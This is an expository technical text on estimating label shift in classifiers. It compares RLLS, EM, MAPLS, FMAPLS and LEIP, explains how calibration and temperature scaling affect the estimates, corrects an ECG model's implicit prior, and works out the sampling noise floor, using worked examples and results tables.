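They add a second safeguard, ŵ = 1 + λθ̂, where λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the weights can move from 1. In an experiment with 1,000 source items from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ignoring the weights (λ = 0) gave the most accurate retrained classifier when there were very few test items. Intermediate values were best for roughly 10 to 500 test items, and full weights (λ = 1) for more than 1,000. Shrinking the weights makes sense for retraining a classifier, but it biases an estimate of severity because it multiplies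 the estimated total variation by λ. In the running example, λ = 0.5 would give 0.20 instead of 0.40.

RLLS has two theoretical advantages over BBSE. Its error bound holds for any number of source items, and the part of the bound due to test sampling doesn't grow with the number of classes. It was also more accurate than BBSE in the original ten-class experiments, sometimes with a tenth of the error. The benchmark *RLSbench* (2023) uses it as the default estimator.

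The method does much worse with many classes and imbalanced training data. Ye and colleagues used its weights to adjust classifiers trained on ImageNet-LT and on a similarly imbalanced set of photographs of places. In 35 of 36 comparisons, the adjusted classifier had the same accuracy as the unadjusted one to two decimal places. The penalty had probably pushed nearly all the weights back to 1.

### The EM algorithm

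Inverting a hard confusion matrix treats a prediction made with probability 0.51 the same as one made with probability 0.99. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses the probabilities themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, made it popular for this task in 2002, although Tasche points out that Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976. Write fᵢ(x) for the probability that the classifier gives class i on test item x. The algorithm then runs as follows:

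1. Start with q equal to the training prior p.
2. For each test item, multiply the probability of each class by the current weight qᵢ/pᵢ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1 (the E-step): rᵢ(x) = (qᵢ/pᵢ) fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ (qⱼ/pⱼ) fⱼ(x).
3. Set the new qᵢ to the average of rᵢ(x) over all test items (the M-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

The E-step uses Bayes' rule to convert each predicted probability from one that was right for the training class frequencies into one that is right for the current estimate of the test class frequencies. The M-step averages the converted probabilities over the test examples to get a better estimate.

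To run this on the example, suppose that the classifier outputs one of three sets of probabilities, depending on its top prediction, and that all of them are calibrated on the source data. Dividing each row of J by its total gives

- (0.935, 0.046, 0.018) when it predicts class 1
- (0.218, 0.714, 0.068) when it predicts class 2
- (0.198, 0.185, 0.617) when it predicts class 3.

In the first round all the weights are 1, so the result is the ordinary soft count. For class 3 this is 0.545 × 0.018 + 0.286 × 0.068 + 0.169 × 0.617, or about 0.134. The weights for the second round are therefore (0.76, 1.74, 2.68). These weights change the probabilities for an item whose top prediction is class 2 from (0.218, 0.714, 0.068) to (0.104, 0.782, 0.115). Averaging the new probabilities over all items raises q₃ to 0.196.

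| Round | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Total variation from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.261 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.301 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 0.312 | 0.234 | 0.346 |
| 7 | 0.405 | 0.307 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

The soft count understates the shift even more than the hard count does here. Stopping the algorithm early would leave part of that bias in the severity estimate.

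Each round increases the likelihood of the test inputs, which is the product over all items of Σᵢ p(x|i) qᵢ. We don't know p(x|i), but under label shift it is proportional to fᵢ(x)/pᵢ, with a factor that doesn't depend on q. Maximising the likelihood therefore means maximising

Σₓ ln Σᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ) fᵢ(x).

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the function EM maximizes is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. This resolves Saerens and colleagues' concern that the algorithm might get stuck at a local maximum. Garg, Wu and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges to the true class frequencies if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated on source data and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE needs only invertibility, and EM's estimate can be badly wrong when the probabilities are not calibrated.

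In the worked example, EM used probabilities from the confusion matrix and gave the same answer as inversion. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, EM and BBSE also performed similarly when EM used only the confusion matrix. With finer-grained probabilities, EM's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of BBSE's. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that BBSE discards, rather than to maximum likelihood itself.

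The original experiments already favoured EM. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 items. These are averages over ten runs:

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
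| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods still give estimates that are too close to the training share of 50%, so they would understate the shift. The confusion matrix method probably does this because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix on the network's own training data, where the network makes fewer errors, so the correction was too weak. Overconfident probabilities would have a similar effect on EM.

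### Fisher consistency

An estimator can be wrong because the sample is small or because the method is wrong, and more data fixes only the first problem. Fisher consistency is a test for the second. In Tasche's definition, an estimator is Fisher consistent for a family of test distributions if it returns the exact class frequencies for every distribution in the family when applied to the whole population. Tasche treats this as a minimum requirement because it doesn't limit the error in a finite sample.

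Tasche checked whether three estimators for two-class problems are Fisher consistent under label shift. Adjusted count has this property if it uses the true error rates, and EM has it if it uses the true class probabilities. Raw counts lack it, as the running example shows.

Xue and Weiss proposed the third estimator, CDE-Iterate, in 2009 as an equivalent of EM that needs only top predictions. It counts the predictions, retrains the classifier as if those counts were the true class mix, and repeats. Tasche proves that this process converges, but gives a counterexample in which it converges to the wrong class frequencies.

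In the running example, the first count is (0.545, 0.286, 0.169). If we reweight the three sets of probabilities to match it, each one keeps the same top class, so the second count is identical to the first and the process stops at the raw hard count. EM avoids this problem because its averages change whenever the probabilities do, even if no item's top class changes.

EM also gives correct estimates under a wider family of shifts, in which the ratio between the classes' densities at each input stays the same even if the densities themselves change. Tasche shows that adjusted count can fail in this wider family.

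### Bayesian estimators

With many classes and few examples of some, even a consistent estimator can be very noisy. Ye and colleagues reduce the noise by placing a prior distribution on q. They use a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for frequencies that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to the product of qᵢ^(αᵢ − 1) over the classes, and larger parameters αᵢ represent more confidence.

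Their method, maximum a posteriori label shift (MAPLS), finds the most probable q given the prior and the test data. It is the EM algorithm with one change, in the M-step:

qᵢ ← (Σₓ rᵢ(x) + αᵢ − 1) / (m + Σⱼ(αⱼ − 1)).

The prior acts like αᵢ − 1 extra test items of class i. If all the αᵢ are equal, the update becomes λ times the usual average plus (1 − λ)/k, so the prior pulls the estimate towards equal class frequencies.

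When the training data are imbalanced, that pull can make the severity estimate too high. For the running classifier with λ = 0.9 and test data with no label shift, the estimate settles at about (0.72, 0.17, 0.11), which gives a severity of 0.08 instead of zero. RLLS tends to underestimate severity because it pulls towards the training prior.

Ye and colleagues normally set λ after a first run of plain EM, rather than fixing it in advance. Their formula gives the data less weight when the training classes are imbalanced, when the apparent shift is large, or when the first estimate is close to uniform. They tuned it for problems with 100 or more classes, and it doesn't work well with three. For the same unshifted data, it gives a λ of about 0.35, an estimate of about (0.43, 0.29, 0.28) and a severity of 0.37. More test data would not help, because the formula doesn't depend on the sample size.

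MAPLS did well in the settings it was built for. On ImageNet-LT, its mean squared weight errors were 3 to 21, against 24 to 91 for plain EM. Ye and colleagues also sample from the full posterior distribution of q to gauge how uncertain the estimate is.

In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) try to avoid the fixed pull towards the uniform distribution. In every round, their method, FMAPLS, sets the Dirichlet parameters proportional to the current estimate of q. An online version can handle a stream of data by updating q after each test item.

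They trained image classifiers on long-tailed data, in which class sizes fall steadily from common to rare. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the rarest class was between 20% and 2% as common as the most common one. The test data were also imbalanced, with the class order shuffled or with random frequencies drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Hu and Barria averaged 100 trials and measured the KL divergence from the true to the estimated frequencies, so lower is better. They also measured accuracy after reweighting the classifier's probabilities. The table gives both for the most imbalanced shuffled test sets, where the rarest class was 2% as common as the most common one:

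| Method | CIFAR-100, training ratio 20% | CIFAR-100, training ratio 10% | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.109 (68.5%) | 0.190 (63.4%) | 1.584 (46.0%) |
| BBSE | 0.069 (68.3%) | 0.145 (63.3%) | 0.351 (50.9%) |
| RLLS | 0.606 (63.0%) | 0.740 (57.6%) | 0.967 (45.8%) |
| MAPLS | 0.069 (68.2%) | 0.103 (63.2%) | 0.229 (51.2%) |
| FMAPLS | 0.053 (68.3%) | 0.079 (63.3%) | 0.180 (52.8%) |
| Online FMAPLS | 0.082 (68.1%) | 0.108 (63.1%) | 0.224 (52.2%) |

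FMAPLS had the lowest divergence throughout, about 21% below MAPLS on ImageNet-LT. The gains in classification accuracy were much smaller. On CIFAR-100, plain EM classified slightly more accurately than FMAPLS, even though its estimate of q was at least twice as far off. A better estimator therefore helps more with measuring severity than with improving labels.

RLLS did worse than BBSE in all three columns, which fits the earlier signs that its penalty suppresses real shifts. BBSE became unstable as the training data became more imbalanced. With a training ratio of 2%, its divergence on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.64 to 3.14 across types of test mix, compared with 0.23 to 0.36 for EM.

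It is less clear why FMAPLS beats EM. If we substitute FMAPLS's rule for the Dirichlet parameters into its update for q, the prior cancels out at any fixed point. This leaves the EM solution with one item subtracted from each class, a tiny change when classes have many test items. The advantage may therefore come largely from starting at uniform frequencies and stopping after a set number of rounds, before the estimate converges. If so, the number of rounds has an effect like a prior's, and users would have to choose it carefully.

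### When correction makes the estimate worse

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compares several estimators on problems with ten balanced classes and introduces a new one, LEIP. LEIP first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It goes through the remaining items from most to least confident, reweights each item's probabilities to match the count so far, and adds the new top label to the count. Finally, it reweights and counts all the items again.

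The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Zhang and colleagues used the labelled validation set of 2,500 items to recalibrate the probabilities for every method except the hard count. Each figure is an average over 50 random test mixes.

| Method | Strong shift | Moderate shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | 50.1 | 9.23 | 1.30 |
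| RLLS | 4.66 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| EM | 3.16 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| LEIP | 2.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

LEIP performed best at every level of shift, but it has no guarantee like those for BBSE and EM. Because it counts top labels, it can have the same problem as CDE-Iterate. And if a class doesn't appear among the confident predictions, its weight becomes zero and stays there. This would happen to class 3 in the running example under either threshold that Zhang and colleagues suggest. They assume an accurate classifier whose confident predictions are nearly always right, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but not for a classifier that misses half of a rare class.

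Correction removed most of the hard count's error when the shift was strong, but when it was mild (right-hand column), RLLS was slightly worse than no correction. With 1,000 validation items, the errors under a mild shift were 4.53 for RLLS, 3.94 for EM and 2.12 for LEIP, against 1.41 for the hard count. On MNIST with 500 validation items, the hard count's error was 0.60 and the best corrected estimate's was 2.92. These classifiers were accurate and their training classes were balanced, so the hard count had little bias under a mild shift. The noise from estimating error rates and recalibrating on a small validation set outweighed the bias that correction removed.

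## How does the reliability of the estimate depend on calibration?

Recalibration added some noise to those estimates, but skipping it can cause much larger errors. The size of these errors depends on the estimator, since EM, unlike BBSE, needs calibrated probabilities. There is also more than one form of calibration.

### Three forms of calibration

Confidence calibration concerns only the top prediction. Of the items whose most probable class has a predicted probability of 0.8, 80% should belong to that class. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between top probability and accuracy across bins of items with similar top probabilities. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time when it gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, but only 70% of the time when it gives class 2 the same probability,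 can still have an ECE of zero.

Classwise calibration, also called marginal calibration, is defined for each class separately. For example, 30% of the items to which the classifier gives a 0.3 probability of class 2 should belong to class 2.

Canonical calibration is the strictest form and applies to all the predicted probabilities jointly. Of the items given probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% should belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. In symbols, fᵢ(x) = P(y = i | f(x)) for every class i. With two classes, this is the same as classwise calibration, because one probability determines the other.

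With three classes, EM can be wrong even if the classifier is classwise calibrated. Suppose the classes are equally common and the classifier outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in each of the six possible orders, equally often. The class with 0.6 is right 60% of the time. For the orders (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the class with 0.3 is right 40% of the time and the class with 0.1 never is. For the other three orders, each of these two classes is right 20% of the time. The errors cancel within each class, so the classifier is classwise calibrated. But if every test item belonged to class 1, EM would put 11% of them in class 3, even with unlimited data. Inverting the soft confusion matrix would give the correct proportions.

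| Estimator | Calibration it needs |
|---|---|
| Raw soft count | Classwise, on the test data |
| BBSE and RLLS | None |
| EM | Canonical, on the source data |
| LEIP | The right top class after reweighting, according to its developers |

Calibration alone does not make the estimate reliable. Lecestre (2026) points out in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that a classifier that outputs the training prior for every input is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for estimating q because its predictions never change.

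### Why a calibrated soft count still understates the shift

On source data, a calibrated classifier's soft count, the average of its scores, equals the training prior. For example, if 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive, and 80% of those with a score of 0.8, then the average score equals the overall share of positives. The soft count will be wrong on new data if the class mix has changed.

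With two classes, let S be the score for the positive class, and let p and q be the shares of positives in the training and test data. By calibration, the average score among source positives is E[S²]/p, which equals p + Var(S)/p. The average among source negatives is p − Var(S)/(1 − p). Label shift leaves both averages unchanged, so mixing them in the new proportions gives

mean test score = p + (q − p) × Var(S) / (p(1 − p)),

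where Var(S) is the variance of the scores on source data.

Suppose the share of positives rises from p = 0.2 to q = 0.6 and the variance is 0.08. Positives have an average score of 0.6 and negatives 0.1, so the mean test score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. The soft count has therefore risen by 20 percentage points, half the true increase of 40.

The shrinkage factor, Var(S)/(p(1 − p)), is 0.5 here. It is 1 only if every score is 0 or 1, and it is 0 if every item gets the same score. The soft count of a calibrated classifier therefore lies between p and q, closer to p when the classifier is less certain. Dividing the observed change by the factor gives the true change, 0.20/0.5 = 0.40. This correction needs only p and unlabelled source scores, but it relies on the scores being calibrated.

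### Changing the figure without changing the data

Most neural networks produce a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the top prediction never changes.

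Here is a classifier that fits the example above. It gives 2/11 of the source items a score of 0.80 and the rest a score of 1/15, or 0.067. Both scores are calibrated, and their variance is 0.08. When the share of positives rises to 60%, 5/11 of the items get the high score. The table shows what happens if we change the temperature but keep the same items:

| Temperature | The two scores | Soft count, source | Soft count, test | Change | EM estimate of q |
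|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.431 | 0.255 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.211 | 0.294 | 0.418 | 0.124 | 1.00 |

The raw severity figure is twice as high in the top row as in the bottom row, although the data are identical. A soft severity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the classifier was calibrated.

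EM gives the correct estimate only at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the classifier is overconfident. Its predictions are nearly certain, so EM hardly corrects them, and the estimate of 0.46 is close to the hard count of 5/11. At 2 the classifier is underconfident, and both scores are above the training prior of 0.2. Every item then counts as evidence for the positive class, so EM estimates a positive share of 1. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so without recalibration EM is more likely to understate a shift than to overstate it.

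Inversion gives 0.60 in all three rows. The hard count is the same at every temperature because no score crosses 0.5. The soft version works because the matrix changes along with the scores. At a temperature of 2, the soft count changes by only 0.124, but the average scores of positives and negatives in the labelled source data differ by only 0.311. Dividing the first number by the second gives a shift of 0.40.

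### Why EM needs calibration and BBSE does not

Garg and colleagues explain this by describing both methods as versions of one procedure. First choose a summary z of each input. Then look for weights that make the reweighted source data match the test data on that summary:

Σᵧ p(z, y) wᵧ = q(z) for every z.

For BBSE, z is the predicted class, and p(z, y) can be estimated directly from labelled source data. For EM, z is the full set of predicted probabilities. There are far too many possible sets to estimate p(z, y) for each one, so EM assumes canonical calibration, which means that the class frequencies among source items with output z equal the probabilities in z.

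Garg and colleagues show what happens when calibration fails, using two equally common classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves. The classifier reports one of two probabilities, depending on which side of the midpoint the input falls. EM's error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the true shift. If the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart, the classifier is right 84% of the time. If it reported 95% confidence, EM would estimate every shift at about 76% of its true size. When one class's true share was 90%, EM would estimate 80%. More data would reduce the random variation in the estimate but not this error.

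Their general error bound has the same two sources of error. Up to constants, it is

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ_f) × (1/√m + E(f)),

where m is the number of test items. E(f) is the calibration error, the typical distance on source data between the classifier's probabilities and the actual class frequencies among items with the same output. The last quantity, σ_f, measures how sharply the likelihood curves in its flattest direction. A flat likelihood means that very different weights explain the test data almost equally well.

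More test data shrinks the first term but not the second. If we recalibrate on n labelled source items, E(f) is at most the smallest error that the chosen calibration method can reach, plus a term proportional to 1/√n. More labels shrink the 1/√n term, but lowering the smallest reachable error requires a more flexible calibration method, which needs more labels to fit.

The bound also explains why BBSE is less efficient. Replacing each top prediction with the class frequencies from its row of the confusion matrix is a form of calibration, as the worked example of EM showed. It is very coarse, since it sorts the items into only as many groups as there are classes. The groups are calibrated, but the loss of detail lowers σ_f and so increases the sampling error.

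Garg and colleagues tested this on the two bell curves by averaging the true probabilities within bins. With more bins, σ_f rose and the error in the weights fell. The confusion matrix gave a σ_f of 0.195, well below the value for four or more bins. If the probabilities had to be estimated from a fixed amount of real calibration data, using too many bins would cause overfitting.

### Temperature scaling and its bias-corrected form

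The standard way to calibrate a trained network is to fit a simple adjustment to its logits on held-out labelled data. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, compared four adjustments, which replace the logit zᵢ of class i as follows:

| Method | New logit | Parameters for k classes |
|---|---|---|
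| Temperature scaling | zᵢ/T | 1 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | zᵢ/T + bᵢ | k + 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling | Wᵢzᵢ | k |
| Vector scaling | Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | 2k |

All four methods choose the parameters that give the held-out labels the highest likelihood. The bias terms bᵢ matter most for label shift. At the best fit, the average probability of each class equals its frequency in the held-out data, because otherwise a small change in bᵢ would improve the fit. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can make the probabilities less extreme but still leave the average probability too high for one class and too low for another.

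For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Alexandari and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset and set aside 10,000 training images for calibration and for estimating confusion matrices. They drew ten random test mixes per network at each level of shift. For a medical test, they took an existing model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and split its 3,514 validation images at random 100 times. In the source data 73% of the images were healthy, and they changed this to 50% or 90%. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, for the largest calibration sets:

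| Estimator and calibration | CIFAR-10, severe shift | CIFAR-10, mild shift | CIFAR-100, severe shift | Retina, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, none | 7.95 | 0.60 | 1,716 | 56.7 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.58 | 305 | 52.7 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.22 | 0.47 | 116 | 10.4 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.20 | 0.45 | 86 | 9.5 |
| Soft BBSE, none | 0.92 | 0.47 | 443 | 25.6 |
| Soft BBSE, BCTS | 1.04 | 0.48 | 304 | 14.2 |

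Without calibration, EM had a larger error than BBSE in every column. Calibrating with BCTS cut EM's error under a severe shift on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 36, to well below BBSE's. BBSE's error on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on calibration.

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 2.7% to 1.0%, close to the 0.9% for BCTS, but reduced EM's error under a severe shift by only 13%. A low ECE is therefore poor evidence that EM will work, because ECE measures only confidence calibration. Alexandari and colleagues found that the likelihood of held-out labels was a better guide.

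Calibration mattered less in other settings. Under a mild shift on CIFAR-10, all the estimates were similar. When half of the retina images were healthy, EM's error was 0.197 without calibration and 0.195 with BCTS. Under a mild shift on CIFAR-100, soft RLLS had a lower error than EM when both used BCTS (0.073 versus 0.088).

### Which source prior to use in EM

EM divides by the training prior, which we can get by counting source labels or by averaging the calibrated probabilities over source data. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, without a shift, EM returns the prior it started from only if that prior is the average probability. For example, both scores from our classifier with a temperature of 2 are above 0.2, the prior from counting labels, so EM with that prior would estimate 100% positives even on source data. With the average score of 0.294 as the prior, EM would correctly estimate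 no shift.

On the retina images, after temperature scaling, correcting the predictions with EM and label counts lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points when 50% of the images were healthy, and by 92 points when 90% were. Correcting them with EM and average probabilities raised accuracy by two or three points.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, with 2,500 validation images and a strong shift, EM's error (again multiplied by 1,000) was 9.53 with average probabilities but 2.47 with label counts. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 has balanced classes, whereas the retina data have several rare ones, and a small bias in a rare class's prior causes a large error in its weight. Another is that Zhang and colleagues may have changed the prior only in the final division that turns q into weights, not inside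 EM.

Bias correction largely removes the problem, because it makes the two priors match on the calibration data. With BCTS, the choice of prior did not change median accuracy on the retina images and barely changed EM's error on CIFAR-10 under a strong shift.

### Is a weaker form of calibration enough?

Lecestre gives a bound for finite samples that shows what each form of calibration provides. If the classifier is canonically calibrated and distinguishes the classes, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

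‖q̂ − q‖₁² ≤ (k ln(m/k) + ξ) / (C m),

where k is the number of classes and ‖q̂ − q‖₁ is twice the total variation distance between q̂ and q. The bound therefore also limits the error in a severity figure based on total variation. The error shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√m, as it would if the classifier knew the true probability of each class for every input. The constant C can be much smaller for a classifier that is merely calibrated, which makes the error larger. The bound is useful for the rate but not for the size of the error, since one of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million.

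With only classwise calibration, the bound has an extra term that more test data cannot reduce. This term depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, with each class's error multiplied by its importance weight. In the three-class running example, an error in the probability of class 3 would be multiplied by six. Lecestre concludes that classwise calibration does not seem to be enough for consistency, and the example with six orders shows that it isn't.

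Zhang and colleagues argue that their method, LEIP, can work without complete calibration. LEIP counts top labels one item at a time and never averages probabilities, so it needs only the right top class after the probabilities are reweighted for the new class mix. They concede that getting this right for every possible mix would require complete calibration, but argue that most mixes require less.

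Their results on CIFAR-10 give this argument limited support. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 validation images and average probabilities as the source prior:

| Calibration | Strong shift: RLLS | Strong: EM | Strong: LEIP | Mild shift: RLLS | Mild: EM | Mild: LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
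| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| No-bias vector scaling | 4.12 | 3.57 | 3.25 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.35 |

LEIP had a lower error than EM in every row of the table. But under a strong shift, calibrating the classifier with vector scaling reduced both methods' errors by a factor of about 16, so LEIP depended on calibration as much as EM did. Without calibration, RLLS had less than half of LEIP's error under that shift. Under a moderate shift, LEIP had a higher error than RLLS only when the classifier was uncalibrated (2.83 compared with 2.55).

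On MNIST, LEIP did worse than both EM and RLLS after temperature scaling with 1,500 validation images, at all three levels of shift. LEIP did much better when the source prior came from label counts. For example, its error on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling and a strong shift fell from 7.57 to 1.97, well below RLLS's 5.03. Even so, a calibration method with bias terms is the safest choice for LEIP, as it is for EM.

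### Calibration after the shift

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on source data is no longer calibrated after a label shift. In the two-class example, 80% of items with a score of 0.80 are positive in the source data, but 96% are positive in the test data. For items with the low score, the share rises from 6.7% to 30%. If we know q, we can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule, as EM does in its E-step, by multiplying each class's probability by its importance weight and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

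With two classes, this multiplies the odds of the positive class by q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)), which is 6 here. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, so the new odds are 24 to 1, which gives a corrected score of 0.96. The corrected scores average 0.60, the true share of positives.

The correction restores calibration only if the original probabilities were canonically calibrated on source data and q is right. Checking the result would normally require test labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, derived an estimate of the calibration error that doesn't. For each class and each bin of scores, the share of test items that belong to the class is

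(share of source items that are in the bin and belong to the class) × wᵢ / (share of test items in the bin).

The first quantity comes from labelled source data, the weight from an estimator such as RLLS, and the last quantity from unlabelled test data. In the two-class example, positives in the high-score bin make up 16/110 of all source items, the weight is 3, and the bin contains 5/11 of the test items. The result is 0.96, so the uncorrected score of 0.80 is 0.16 too low.

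LaSCal, the calibration method, chooses the temperature that minimises this estimated error on the test data. Popordanoska and colleagues tried it on image datasets and Amazon reviews with balanced test classes. The table shows the classwise calibration error, averaged over four models per dataset:

| Dataset | No calibration | Temperature scaling on source data | EM with BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
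| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal and EM with BCTS had similar results on two of the datasets. LaSCal's large gain on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks, because it chose a much higher temperature there than related methods did. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed this and suspected that the optimisation process was the cause. A very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1/100. Such predictions are well calibrated on a balanced test set with 100 classes, but they give almost no information about any particular image.

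In a test on tissue images with and without tumours, the error estimate stayed close to the true error at every level of shift, though it became more variable as the shift grew. The source data had five negatives for every positive, and the test mix ranged from the same ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimate was too high with 1,000 items, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that it needs about 4,000.

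LaSCal cannot replace calibration on source data for estimating severity, because it needs the importance weights first. If the estimated weights are wrong, the calibration estimate will be wrong as well.

### Models with a different implicit prior

Developers often give rare classes more weight in training or oversample them. The model then learns probabilities for an artificial class mix. If class i has frequency pᵢ in the training set and weight vᵢ, the implicit prior πᵢ is proportional to vᵢpᵢ. Weights that balance the classes make this prior uniform, whatever the training frequencies.

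If the developers of the two-class classifier had balanced the classes in this way, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.22 instead of 0.80 and 0.067. The soft count on source data would be 0.353, which looks like a shift of 15 percentage points from the training frequency of 0.2, although there is no shift. The error would be even larger with EM, which would estimate 100% positives because both scores are above 0.2.

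EM gives the right q for any test mix if p in its weights is replaced with the implicit prior π, here 0.5. Using the average source score as the prior only partly solves the problem. EM then correctly finds no shift on source data, but it would estimate 94% positives when the true share is 60%. If π is unknown, recalibrating with BCTS on labelled source data is safer.

The effect can be large. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) examined EchoNext-Mini, a released model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of each of eleven heart conditions and of having any of them. On the model's own benchmark, 5.3% of the recordings came with a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the average predicted probability was 34%. The averages for all eleven conditions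 were between 26% and 40%, although their prevalences ranged from 0.4% to 19.5%. Comparing these soft counts with the training frequencies would therefore suggest very large label shifts, even though the data had not shifted.

The paper doesn't say that the developers balanced the classes, but the model behaves as if its prior were 50% for every condition. The bias terms in its final layer are all within 0.05 of zero, and they would have to be very different for the outputs to reflect the conditions' real frequencies.

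Otabor and colleagues corrected each predicted probability by adding ln(p/(1 − p)), the logit of the condition's training prevalence p, to its logit. This is the Bayes correction for changing the prior from 50% to p. For a condition with a training prevalence of 5%, it turns a predicted probability of 0.50 into 0.05. Across the model's twelve outputs, the average gap between mean predicted probability and actual prevalence fell from 0.251 to 0.014.

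The same correction reduced the average gap from 0.270 to 0.023 on 45,878 patients at another hospital, without using any of their diagnoses. It corrects the model only to the training prevalence, so some of the remaining gap could come from label shift. For fast backflow through the tricuspid valve, prevalence was 6.9% on the benchmark and 12.7% at the new hospital, and the corrected soft count fell between them at 9.1%, as the shrinkage formula predicts. But for a weak left ventricle, prevalence fell from 17.7% to 16.0% while the corrected soft count was 21.6%, which is hard to explain by label shift alone.

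## How large must a departure be before it exceeds sampling noise?

Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same mix of classes, or of predicted classes, so any measure of severity will almost always be above zero even when nothing has shifted. The average distance that chance alone produces is the noise floor, and a shift has to be larger than this to be detectable.

### The noise floor

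Suppose the class mix in the running example has not changed. Each test item then has a probability of 0.8125, 0.147 or 0.0405 of landing in predicted class 1, 2 or 3, as on source data. Call these probabilities rᵢ. In a sample of m test items, the share predicted as class i has a standard deviation of √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/m). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute deviations, so

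E[TV] ≈ Σᵢ √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(2πm)).

In the running example, the average departure due to chance is 0.376/√m for m test items, which is 0.038 for 100 items and 0.0038 for 10,000. Chance alone produces a departure more than about twice the average one time in twenty, so the 5% limits are roughly 0.08 and 0.008. The raw figure of 0.2675 is well above the limit even with 100 items. But a true shift of 0.05 would move the predictions by at most 0.035, which is less than the average departure due to chance with 100 items.

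The formula is an approximation, but *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) gives bounds that hold for any sample size. With k classes and m items, the expected total variation is at most ½√(k/m), and the probability that the total variation exceeds its expected value by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). The bounds are conservative; for three classes and 100 items, the first is 0.087, more than twice the approximate expected value.

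The floor rises with the number of classes, because each class adds its own deviation. For k equally common classes, the approximation becomes √((k − 1)/(2πm)). With 1,000 test items, the floor is 0.018 for three classes, 0.038 for ten and 0.13 for a hundred. Lowering the floor to 0.01 with a hundred classes would take about 158,000 items.

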